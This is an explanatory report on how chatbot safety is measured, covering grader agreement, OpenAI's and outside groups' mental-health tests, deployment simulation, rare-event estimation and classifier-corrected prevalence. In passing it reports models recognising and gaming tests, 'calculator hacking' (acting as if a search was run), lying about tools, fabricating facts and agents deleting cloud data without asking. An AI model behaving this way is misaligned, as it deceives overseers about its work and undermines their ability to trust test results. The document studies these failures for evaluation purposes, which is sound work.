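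Outside researchers also write fixed questions designed to provoke failures. In a study described by BMJ (2026), researchers asked five popular chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, using prompts meant to "strain" them towards misinformation. Tests like this show that a failure is possible and roughly what provokes it, but not how often it happens to people who aren't trying to provoke it.

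Ibrahim and colleagues found that long conversations with ordinary users get the least attention. Most multi-turn tests assume a malicious user, and most tests of ordinary requests stop after one turn, so they miss cases such as a lonely person who talks to an assistant every night.

### Checking the graders

A grader's verdict is only useful if another competent grader would usually reach it too. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians who judged whether replies were desirable agreed with each other 71–77% of the time. Some of that agreement would happen by luck. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two graders, corrects for this:

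$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of replies on which the graders agree and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Percentage agreement on its own is a poor measure of how reliable the graders are, because chance agreement depends on how often they reject replies. If the clinicians agree on 74% of replies and each rejects half, chance agreement is 50% and kappa is 0.48. If each rejects only one in five, chance agreement rises to 68% and kappa falls to 0.19.

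Safety seems particularly hard to agree on. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries*, a study in Nigeria, reports a kappa of 0.44–0.50 for clinicians' safety ratings, lower than for their other ratings. Clinicians may differ in how much risk they tolerate and how much cautionary language they expect. Agreement can be much higher when the subject is narrow and the criteria are explicit. In *A comparative evaluation of generative AI chatbots for patient-oriented advice*, which tested answers about diabetic nerve pain, five reviewers reached a kappa of 0.874 on safety.

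But graders can agree and still be wrong, especially if they all apply the same poor rule. *Safety, accuracy, information quality, readability, and supportive communication of LLM-based chatbots*, a test of advice on mouth ulcers, reports a kappa of 0.855 for safety and cautions that such figures measure only consistency. The reviewers judged 16 of the 150 answers potentially unsafe. Excluding the five with only minor consequences leaves 11, so the failure rate depends on how serious a problem must be to count as a failure.

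Agreement between model graders and clinicians varies widely. In *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*, a study of chatbots for rheumatology patients, a model's ratings of how closely answers followed medical guidelines agreed only weakly with physicians' ratings (0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement). Bentley and colleagues found much closer agreement, 0.81, between a model and the consensus of a group of clinicians who used the same scoring guide. Using a consensus evens out differences in how individual clinicians score.

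Weilnhammer and colleagues compared their grading model with individual clinicians, using 488 ratings from 27 of them. The model's score for an exchange had a correlation of 0.49 with a clinician's, while two clinicians' scores for the same exchange had a correlation of 0.41. They concluded that the model was at least as reliable as another clinician. That seems fair, but it isn't a demanding standard, since a correlation of 0.49 accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in scores. Microsoft AI funded this part of the work, and its own chatbot, Copilot, was not among those tested.

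By contrast, two graders from different companies, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2, had a correlation of 0.91 when they scored whole conversations. Whole conversations may be easier to score than single exchanges. Models trained on similar data may also learn to judge in similar ways, in which case a second model would not catch the first one's mistakes. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues recommend a grader from a different family than the model under test, but reserve the final assessment for human experts.

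### OpenAI's tests of October 2025

OpenAI has described one of the more detailed examples of the whole process. In October 2025 it reported on an update to GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, that concerned three areas: psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance on AI. It followed five steps:

1. Define the problem by mapping the types of potential harm.
2. Begin to measure it, using tests, real conversations and research with users.
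3. Have outside mental-health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
4. Reduce the risk by training the model further and changing the product.
5. Keep measuring, and make further changes where needed.

The company wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and the ideal and undesired replies to them. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners contributed over several months by writing ideal replies, analysing the model's replies, rating the safety of different models and advising on the general approach.

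An automated grader then scored the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area. Clinicians compared the new version with an older model, GPT-4o, on more than 1,800 replies. OpenAI also estimated how much less common undesired replies had become in production traffic, meaning real users' conversations with a released assistant.

| Area | Automated score, old to new GPT-5 | Drop in failures implied by that score | Estimated drop in production traffic | Drop according to clinicians, compared with GPT-4o |
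|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 27% to 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% to 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

All three methods showed an improvement, but its size varied. For psychosis and mania, the automated score implies that failures fell by nearly 90%, while the clinicians found a drop of about 40%. One possible reason is that the clinicians' baseline was GPT-4o rather than the older GPT-5. They would have seen less improvement if GPT-4o already handled these conversations better.

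Another possible reason is that OpenAI used the same guides to train the model and track its performance. A high score then shows that the model learned the guide. If the guide omits something a clinician would care about, the model may never learn it and the automated grader won't check for it.

### Why these scores are not failure rates in ordinary use

OpenAI tested ChatGPT on conversations that were likely to produce bad replies, because a test on which every model scores nearly 100% can't show whether a new model is better. It also rated each reply on several safety conditions, so a reply could fall short without being dangerous. A score of 92% therefore doesn't mean that ChatGPT failed 8% of users with signs of psychosis or mania.

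The overall failure rate depends on how common such hard conversations are. Suppose that 2% of relevant conversations are as hard as those in the test, and that the model fails in 8% of these and in 0.1% of the rest. Its overall failure rate is

$$0.02 \times 8\% + 0.98 \times 0.1\% \approx 0.26\%.$$

If 20% of relevant conversations are that hard, the overall rate is about 1.7%, more than six times as high, even though the test score is 92% in both cases.

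Choosing hard cases can also exaggerate an improvement. If a model fails at random in 10% of conversations and a developer builds a test from 1,000 conversations in which it failed, the model's recorded score on that test is 0%. The same model would score about 90% if the developer ran it again. Real failures are less random, so the effect would be smaller. A developer can avoid it by rerunning the old model on the finished test set to get a new baseline.

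OpenAI built a separate set of long conversations, based on real situations and again selected because failure was likely. It estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in them. In an earlier assessment of ChatGPT, Common Sense Media had warned that AI becomes less safe during extended conversations. A model can be reliable in most long conversations and still do worse in them than in short ones, so both can be true.

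All these figures describe ChatGPT in October 2025. OpenAI said it would add emotional reliance and mental-health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for future models. It also warned that later results might not be directly comparable, because it expected to change its definitions and methods. A higher score for a newer model is therefore hard to interpret unless OpenAI also runs the older model on the new test.

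### Doctors grade 888 answers

Draelos and colleagues collected 888 answers from the public websites of Claude, Gemini, Llama and ChatGPT (GPT-4o), almost all of them in the last four months of 2024. Fifteen physicians graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They judged 21.6% of Claude's answers problematic and 43.2% of Llama's, with the other two in between. The share they judged unsafe ranged from 5% for Claude to 13% for Llama and ChatGPT.

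Only one physician graded each question, so we don't know how often a second physician would have agreed. The comparison between chatbots is more reliable than the rates themselves because the same physician graded all four answers to a question, so a strict physician would have lowered every chatbot's score.

The models are old, but newer tests have found similar rates of unsafe answers. In the September 2026 test on diabetic nerve pain, reviewers judged 9.3% of 300 answers unsafe or potentially unsafe. The tests' subjects and definitions differ too much to show whether chatbots have improved. Even good answers may not be enough. ScienceAlert described a study in which chatbots alone were right almost 95% of the time, but people who used them were right less than 35% of the time.

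### ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested ChatGPT as teenagers would use it, with accounts registered to users aged 13 to 17. It ran a full set of prompts before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a collection of settings and filters for younger users, in August 2026. After the launch, it repeated the prompts on the same kinds of account.

Of the 201 prompts that called for a crisis resource, 77% received one before the launch and 74% afterwards. The difference is about six prompts and could easily be chance. The share of replies that named a crisis hotline fell further, from 33% to 23%. Changes in some areas were much larger, with hotline referrals falling from 63% to 3% on depression prompts and rising from 4% to 58% on prompts about substance use.

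The Youth AI Safety Institute expects products to respond correctly to at least 95% of clear crisis disclosures. Its *How we conduct AI risk assessments* justifies this threshold because missing one can be fatal. ChatGPT fell short on suicide and self-harm, psychosis and mania, and eating disorders, and the Institute rated it an "unacceptable risk" for everyone under 18.

The detailed findings are more favourable than the rating. ChatGPT did not directly facilitate suicide, self-harm or eating disorders in the tests, and clinical reviewers judged much of its crisis advice sound. Replies were about half as long after the launch, though harder to read. The loss of follow-up questions is more worrying. Nearly every reply to a crisis prompt contained a question before the launch, often about whether the teenager was in immediate danger, but only 13% did afterwards.

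The Institute can't be certain that the teen mode caused any of these changes, because OpenAI may have altered the underlying model between the two rounds of testing. It also didn't calculate how often its graders agreed.

OpenAI disputed a different part of the assessment, on alerts to parents. Testers had linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and written explicitly about suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for anywhere from under five minutes to an hour. None of these accounts triggered an alert, while two accounts that testers had used for weeks triggered four in total. The Institute inferred that alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager says.

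According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI replied that most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. OpenAI had told the Institute that alerts can work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. The Institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer than that and others had not. It stood by its interpretation.

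OpenAI's explanation fits much of the evidence, since an account with weeks of history has usually been linked for weeks too. The accounts linked for more than three hours are evidence against it, and that evidence is stronger the more of them there were. A delay in activating parental controls wouldn't explain why ChatGPT's replies left out crisis resources.

### Why developers and outsiders get different results

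On 27 October 2025, OpenAI reported scores of 91% or more in all three areas it tested. Less than three weeks later, Common Sense Media rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for mental-health support. Such results can look contradictory because the tests behind them rarely measure the same thing.

| Test | Material | System | What counts as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | Over 1,000 hard conversations per area | Updated GPT-5 | The reply follows OpenAI's guide | 91–97% |
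| Draelos and colleagues, late 2024 | 222 common health questions | Four public chatbots | The answer is as good as a specialist's | 57–78% |
| Weilnhammer and colleagues, 2026 | Up to ten exchanges with a simulated user | Nine models without consumer features | No pass mark; concern scored from 1 to 10 | 1.02 for the best model, 3.02 for the next |
| Youth AI Safety Institute, August–September 2026 | 201 prompts that call for a crisis resource | ChatGPT on teen accounts | The reply names a hotline, a professional or a general medical resource | 74% |

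The definition of success alone can produce a large gap between results. After the launch of the teen mode, 94% of ChatGPT's replies to the 201 crisis prompts encouraged the teenager to involve a trusted adult. The Institute recorded this but did not count it as a crisis resource. If it had, the result would have been at least 94% instead of 74%. Most clinicians would probably want replies to include both a crisis resource and a suggestion to involve a trusted adult, particularly for a teenager whose parents are part of the problem, but a reader who sees only the 74% might assume that the other replies offered no help.

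Test results also depend on which system is tested. A developer can test a model before the rest of the product exists, while an outsider who uses an ordinary account also tests the filters, the memory and the settings. Testing this way, the Institute found that ChatGPT could interrupt a conversation about psychosis to ask which of two replies the user preferred, which no test of the model alone would have shown. An outsider who tests through a programming interface may blame a company for failures that its product would have caught.

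Developers and outsiders also have different reasons for testing. OpenAI wanted to know whether an update had improved its model, so it reported changes on a deliberately difficult test. The Institute wanted to advise families, so it set a threshold and gave a verdict. Each has interests beyond accuracy. OpenAI sells the product, and Common Sense Media campaigns on children's use of technology while taking money from OpenAI and other companies it evaluates.

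A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which could inflate anyone's results.

OpenAI and the Institute could have clinicians grade the same set of replies under both of their standards to see how much of their disagreement comes from the difference in standards. The Institute has asked OpenAI to share its internal safety definitions and test results, which would be enough to start this comparison.

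## Estimating how often a safeguard will fail in use

A test built from hard cases can show that a new model is better than the last one, but not how often it will fail in use. Estimating the failure rate requires ordinary conversations, and a developer already has millions of them with the model it is about to replace. In deployment simulation, the developer replays the openings of those conversations through the new model before release and counts the bad replies. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tried this at OpenAI with conversations from four versions of GPT-5, then compared the predictions with what happened after release.

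### How deployment simulation works

The method has five steps:

1. Pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to and including that message, and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit over the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Write instructions for a grader for each kind of misbehaviour, including any new ones, and freeze them. The share of simulated replies that the grader marks as bad is the forecast.
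5. After release, run the same frozen graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

Call the new model $X$ and the old one $Y$. Williams and colleagues write $X \to Y$ for replies by $X$ to openings taken from conversations with $Y$. For a category of misbehaviour $c$, the simulated rate is $r_c(X \to Y)$ and the realised rate, measured after release, is $r_c(X)$. The forecast is simply

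$$r_c(X) \approx r_c(X \to Y).$$

Freezing the graders means that a gap between the two rates can't come from a change in the standard, but the graders can still be wrong. If they miss half of all bad replies both before and after release, the forecast can look perfect even though both rates are half their true values.

The rates are the share of all replies that failed, including replies in conversations where the safeguard wasn't relevant. In real use, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe help with self-harm in 3.7 of every 100,000 replies. If one reply in 1,000 came in a conversation about self-harm, the failure rate in those conversations would be 3.7%. If one in 100 did, it would be 0.37%. A developer therefore needs a separate estimate of how common relevant conversations are before it can compare a forecast with a claim like the one about self-harm.

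### What the forecasts got right

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. Of the 20 categories they tracked, eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or encouraging emotional reliance, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing search results. They left out business accounts, conversations with file attachments and Temporary Chats, which people may well prefer for sensitive subjects.

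A developer deciding whether to release a model first wants to know which problems will get worse. In 13 cases, the rate of a behaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between versions. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%). OpenAI's existing tests, which use real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in 7 (54%). Three of the existing tests' six misses concerned extremism, where they had recorded no failures for any version and so predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation's lead narrows to 9 correct out of 10, against 7 for the existing tests.

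The simulation also predicts the rates themselves. Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each of three releases, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a behaviour with a true rate of 10 in 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some of these behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, and forecasts that only ranked them in roughly the right order would also score well.

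GPT-5.1 introduced "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers simulated that release in retrospect and found that the audit for new faults would have caught the behaviour beforehand. They know of no other new fault from the period, so nobody knows how many others such an audit would miss.

### Where the forecasts failed

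Before looking at how GPT-5.4 behaved in use, the researchers registered a comparison between their simulation and a simple forecast that every rate would stay as it was under GPT-5.2. The simulation did not beat the simple forecast. It was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score, which measures how surprising the real counts are under each forecast, was slightly worse. The p-value was 0.66, so a method with no advantage would do at least this well about two-thirds of the time.

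The table gives six of the 20 categories, in bad replies per 100,000.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
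| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's forecast for lying about tools was very accurate, and a forecast that assumed no change would have been wrong. But the simulation also predicted that calculator hacking would nearly disappear, when in fact the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast. The rate of emotional reliance was three times the forecast, an error that matters more to anyone worried about lonely or distressed users.

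Williams and colleagues point out that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, which favours a forecast of no change. In the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the no-change forecast in 8. That is encouraging, but they selected those categories using the outcome, which guarantees that the no-change forecast was wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in each. A developer can't know before release which categories will change that much.

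OpenAI first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026. It improved the simulation after the model came out and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The March forecasts had no clear advantage over the no-change forecast (p = 0.64) or over rates estimated from the existing tests (p = 0.13). The final forecasts did better than the test-based rates (p = 0.047), but the researchers had corrected an error in the analysis after seeing the outcomes, and they say this result should not count as confirmation.

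Some of the error is due to chance. The GPT-5.2 data came from about 200,000 conversations. If each supplied one opening, the self-harm forecast was based on about 11 bad replies and the calculator-hacking forecast on three or four.

### Two sources of error

A forecast can go wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because people talk to the new model about different things. To separate the two, the researchers ran one more simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to openings from its own real conversations. The total error then splits into two factors:

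$$\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r_c(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r_c(5.4)}}_{\text{test environment}}$$

The factor for changed conversations keeps the model and the simulator the same and varies only the openings. The factor for the test environment takes openings from the same period of real use and varies only the surroundings. If one factor doubles the rate and the other halves it, the two errors cancel out and the forecast looks perfect.

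Most of the largest errors came from the test environment. If it had copied the real product perfectly, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated replies with different software from the system that serves ChatGPT, a mismatch they have since fixed. If they are right, later forecasts should be noticeably more accurate.

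Changes in users' conversations may be harder to deal with. Rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, though updates to the model's instructions account for some of that. OpenAI had sampled openings from a long period and now thinks the most recent ones would have worked better. But all four versions ran in much the same product, and a new feature, such as a voice that people enjoy talking to at night, could bring in conversations unlike any in the old data.

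Another limit of the method is that the new model writes only one reply, and the old model wrote all the earlier ones. Williams and colleagues report that, in early experiments, having the new model write several replies in a row didn't improve the estimates much. But Weilnhammer and colleagues found that one bad reply makes later ones slightly worse, so a new model that gradually encourages a delusion might do less harm in the simulation than in a conversation it had shaped from the start.

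### Evaluation awareness

Real conversations are also less likely than invented ones to trigger evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can inflate its scores. Evaluation awareness is more common in recent models than in older ones, and Chow (2026) reported the same trend among Chinese models in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*.

Williams and colleagues used three measures of whether GPT-5.2 recognizes that it is being tested. They had a separate copy of the model read whole conversations and judge whether each came from a test or real use. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee its work.

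The copy classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in every group of traditional tests as tests. It also classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. Metagaming appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of tests for scheming or cheating. On all three measures, the simulated and real rates differed by a factor of at most 2.6.

Most of the clues were obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". When the copy mistook real conversations for tests, the user was often trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The traditional tests in this comparison covered coding, mathematics, scheming and cheating. None involved a distressed user, so the study doesn't show how easily a model would spot the mental-health tests described earlier. A model that can recognise a test when asked may also not act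 on that awareness, although the researchers' monitors judged that awareness influenced decisions more often in the scheming and cheating tests than in the simulations.

### Simulating agents

Agents are harder to simulate because one coding task may involve hundreds of commands that read or change files and contact other systems. Letting an unreleased model do this on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to predict.

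OpenAI instead has another language model invent the response to each command. In a test on about 120,000 tasks that its own staff had given to Codex, its coding agent, a judge compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first, the judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time. OpenAI then gave the simulating model the record of the original run, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. This raised the rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

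OpenAI now publishes such forecasts when it releases models. Its safety report for GPT-5.6, from July 2026, has one section on simulated ChatGPT conversations and another on internal use. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for OpenAI's next major model, describes a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, compared with 73 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. That difference is too large to be due to chance.

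The simulation was less convincing this time. A judge mistook the simulated run for the real one in 42.6% of pairs. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. Astra might therefore have behaved well because it suspected a test. To check, OpenAI dropped every task in which either model expressed such a suspicion, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This result supports the comparison between the models, but the check can't detect a suspicion that a model doesn't write down.

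### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, but they can use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations collected between April 2023 and May 2024. Its creators offered free access to older versions of ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their chats. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 of these conversations, had five OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the rates of bad replies with the rates in real use.

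The predictions were off by a factor of about 3 on average. For dishonesty and similar faults, the average error was a factor of 3.6 when the grader could read the model's reasoning and 4.0 when, like most outsiders, it could not. About 95% of predictions fell within a factor of 11 of the true rate. Conversations from 2023 brought out calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at close to its real rate, though the behavior did not exist when people wrote them. In a direct comparison on three models, Williams and colleagues found an average error of a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private data.

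An estimate that is off by a factor of three or four can still show whether a fault affects one reply in 1,000 or one in 100,000. It is much less useful for choosing between two similar models. Comparisons using WildChat identified the better of two models only 63.9% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

WildChat gave far less accurate estimates for six behaviours that Sheahan and Carroll consider closest to agents' work, such as claiming to have finished a task. They report errors about 37 times larger than for the other categories. That figure is hard to reconcile with an average error of 3.6 for a group of eight that includes all six, unless they calculated the two averages differently, so it is safer to conclude only that the errors were much larger. WildChat also provides little evidence about safeguards that weaken in long chats, because about two-thirds of the sampled conversations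 had no more than two user messages.

### When failures are too rare to appear

OpenAI does not expect its simulations to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than about one in 200,000 messages. The self-harm claim discussed earlier allows one failure in 10,000 relevant conversations. If one conversation in 1,000 is relevant, the allowed rate is one failure in ten million conversations overall. At that rate, a simulation of a million conversations would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one failure.

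Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. To test the self-harm claim, a developer could replay only relevant conversations, and by the rule of three, 30,000 without a failure would be enough to support it. This depends on a classifier finding those conversations, including those where the user only hints at suicide. Replaying enough conversations also becomes expensive when the tolerated rate is one in a million or lower.

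### Importance sampling

A cheaper way to study a rare reply is to make it common on purpose. Researchers alter a copy of the model so that it gives harmful replies often, sample from the copy, and then reduce the weight of each harmful reply according to how much more likely the alteration made it. This is importance sampling. If $p(x)$ is the probability that the original model writes reply $x$ to a given prompt, $q(x)$ is the probability that the altered copy does, and $h(x)$ is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $k$ replies by the copy is

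$$\hat{P} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Suppose the original model gives a harmful reply once in 10,000 attempts, and each possible harmful reply is 2,000 times as likely from the copy. The copy then gives one about 20% of the time. If 104 of its 500 replies are harmful, each counts as 1/2,000, and the estimate is

$$\frac{104}{500 \times 2{,}000} = 0.000104,$$

or about 1 in 10,000. With 500 replies from the original model, there would be a 95% chance of seeing no harmful reply at all.

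Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, made such copies by adjusting the model's internal signals while it wrote. On five small, openly available models, they matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. They also showed why one reply per prompt isn't enough. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when they took only its most predictable reply, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when they sampled 10,000 replies to each.

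Small changes in wording greatly affected how often models gave harmful answers. An innocent rephrasing of one request about spreading xenophobia raised the chance that another model, Phi-4, would answer harmfully from about one in a million to about one in five. A precise estimate for one prompt therefore doesn't reliably predict the failure rate for the same request in other words.

Importance sampling can also fail without any visible sign. In the example, suppose the altered copy almost never writes the kinds of reply that make up half of the original model's harmful replies. Most runs of 500 would miss that half and put the risk at about 1 in 20,000. On the rare occasions when the copy did write such a reply, its very large weight would make the estimate far too high. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They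 train the copy to make the event more common while penalising it for differing too much from the original. For events rarer than one in ten million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. Even so, in GPT-2, a small model from 2019, the range that covered 95% of repeated estimates extended to about 16 times too high or too low. Many of the events were simple, such as the appearance of a particular word, because the researchers needed to know the true probability.

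Searching over prompts instead of replies has a similar problem. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), importance sampling often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest events, so the estimate is zero. A developer could easily mistake a zero estimate for proof of safety.

Other methods don't need an altered copy of the model. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model but repeatedly shift effort towards half-written replies that seem to be heading for the event. This still requires access to the model's internal signals. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use only the model's replies. They break a rare event into stages and multiply the chances of getting from each stage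 to the next, so six stages with a 10% chance each give a one-in-a-million chance overall. They tested this with artificial prompts on replies that run on far too long or repeat themselves, and they warn that the results don't estimate how often users will see the behaviour.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Importance sampling gives the risk for prompts that a tester already has. After release, users will send millions of others, and most of the danger may come from a few. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how bad the worst of those will be. They first measure, for each test prompt, the probability that a reply shows the unwanted behaviour. Let $Q(n)$ be the level that only one prompt in $n$ exceeds. They found that for large $n$ it roughly follows

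$$-\log Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-B},$$

where $C$ and $B$ are constants that they fit to the ten riskiest prompts in the test. If the riskiest prompt in 100 has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a chance of one in 10,000, the formula predicts about one in 460 for the riskiest in 10,000 and one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A small test can look safe even though a large release will include prompts that fail often.

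When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they can lead a developer to release a model that isn't ready. In most of these experiments, the researchers used the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a substitute for the probability of any harmful reply because it is easier to compute. Angell and colleagues replaced that substitute with their own estimates and used 30% of a set of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risks in the rest with good accuracy.

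Both studies assume that future prompts will resemble the test prompts. That may be reasonable for people asking about medication, but not for attackers, who reuse and share any wording that works. Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to update the forecast with real prompts after release, to catch a rise in the riskiest ones before it leads to failures.

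## Measuring failures in live conversations

Once an assistant is in use, its developer can measure how often failures happen instead of predicting it. Nobody can read millions of conversations a day, so the developer draws a random sample, has a classifier sort it and asks people to check some of the results. The developer then corrects the estimate for the classifier's mistakes and repeats the process often enough to notice changes in the rate.

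Pinterest, an image-sharing site, does this daily to estimate how much of the content its users see breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model labels the sample about 15 times faster than human reviewers did, at less than a tenth of the cost. The estimates correlate only weakly with users' own reports, so counting complaints would have given different results. The same method works for an assistant if the developer samples users or conversations instead of views.

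### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

The share of users that a classifier flags is not the true prevalence, because it includes false alarms and leaves out missed cases. If $\pi$ is the true prevalence, $r$ the recall and $s$ the specificity, the flagged share $f$ is

$$f = r\pi + (1-s)(1-\pi).$$

The first term is the real cases that the classifier catches, and the second is the false alarms. Solving for $\pi$ gives

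$$\pi = \frac{f + s - 1}{r + s - 1}.$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, from 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes it for language models used as graders.

Suppose that 0.07% of a million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a classifier has 90% recall and 99.9% specificity.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs present | 630 | 70 | 700 |
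| Signs absent | 999 | 998,301 | 999,300 |
| Total | 1,629 | 998,371 | 1,000,000 |

Only 39% of the flags are correct. The flagged share is 0.163%, more than twice the truth, and the formula brings it back down:

$$\frac{0.00163 + 0.999 - 1}{0.9 + 0.999 - 1} \approx 0.0007.$$

The correction matters much less when the thing being counted is common. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) looked for security flaws in add-ons for AI agents, using a classifier with 82.5% recall and 94.2% specificity. The classifier flagged 26.1% of the add-ons, and the corrected figure was 26.5%. A classifier for psychosis with the same specificity would wrongly flag almost 6% of all users.

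For rare signs, the result also depends heavily on how accurately the evaluator knows the specificity. If hand-checking put it at 99.95% in the example above, the corrected prevalence would be 0.13%. At 99.85% it would be 0.014%, and at 99.8% it would be negative. People would have to check roughly 380,000 harmless cases to estimate the specificity to within 0.01 percentage points.

One way around this is to filter first and correct the count afterwards. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looked for pregnancies in police reports of car crashes and warns that, at a prevalence near one in a thousand, the corrected count becomes meaningless unless specificity is almost perfect. The study therefore applied the correction only to reports that had passed a first filter, about 78% of which were real cases. The correction can't recover cases the filter missed unless someone also checks what it rejected.

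Pinterest uses a risk score to make suspicious items more likely to enter the sample, then gives each one less weight in the estimate. Suppose a score puts 10,000 of the million users in a high-risk group that contains 600 of the 700 cases. If experts review 5,000 users from each group, they will find about 300 cases in the high-risk group, each counted as two. In the other group they will usually find one case or none, with each case counted as 198, so their estimate will usually be around 600 or 800. A plain random sample of 10,000 users would contain about seven cases, and the estimate could easily be 400 or 1,100.

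Classifier errors can also distort trends. If an update to the classifier lowers its specificity from 99.9% to 99.8%, the flagged share in the example rises by about 60% even though nobody's behaviour has changed. When Pinterest sees a sudden rise, it labels the same sample again and sends the flags that affect the estimate most to experts before accepting that the change is real. A new version of the assistant can also change how often the classifier errs. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out that evaluators who reuse old figures for recall and specificity assume these rates haven't changed.

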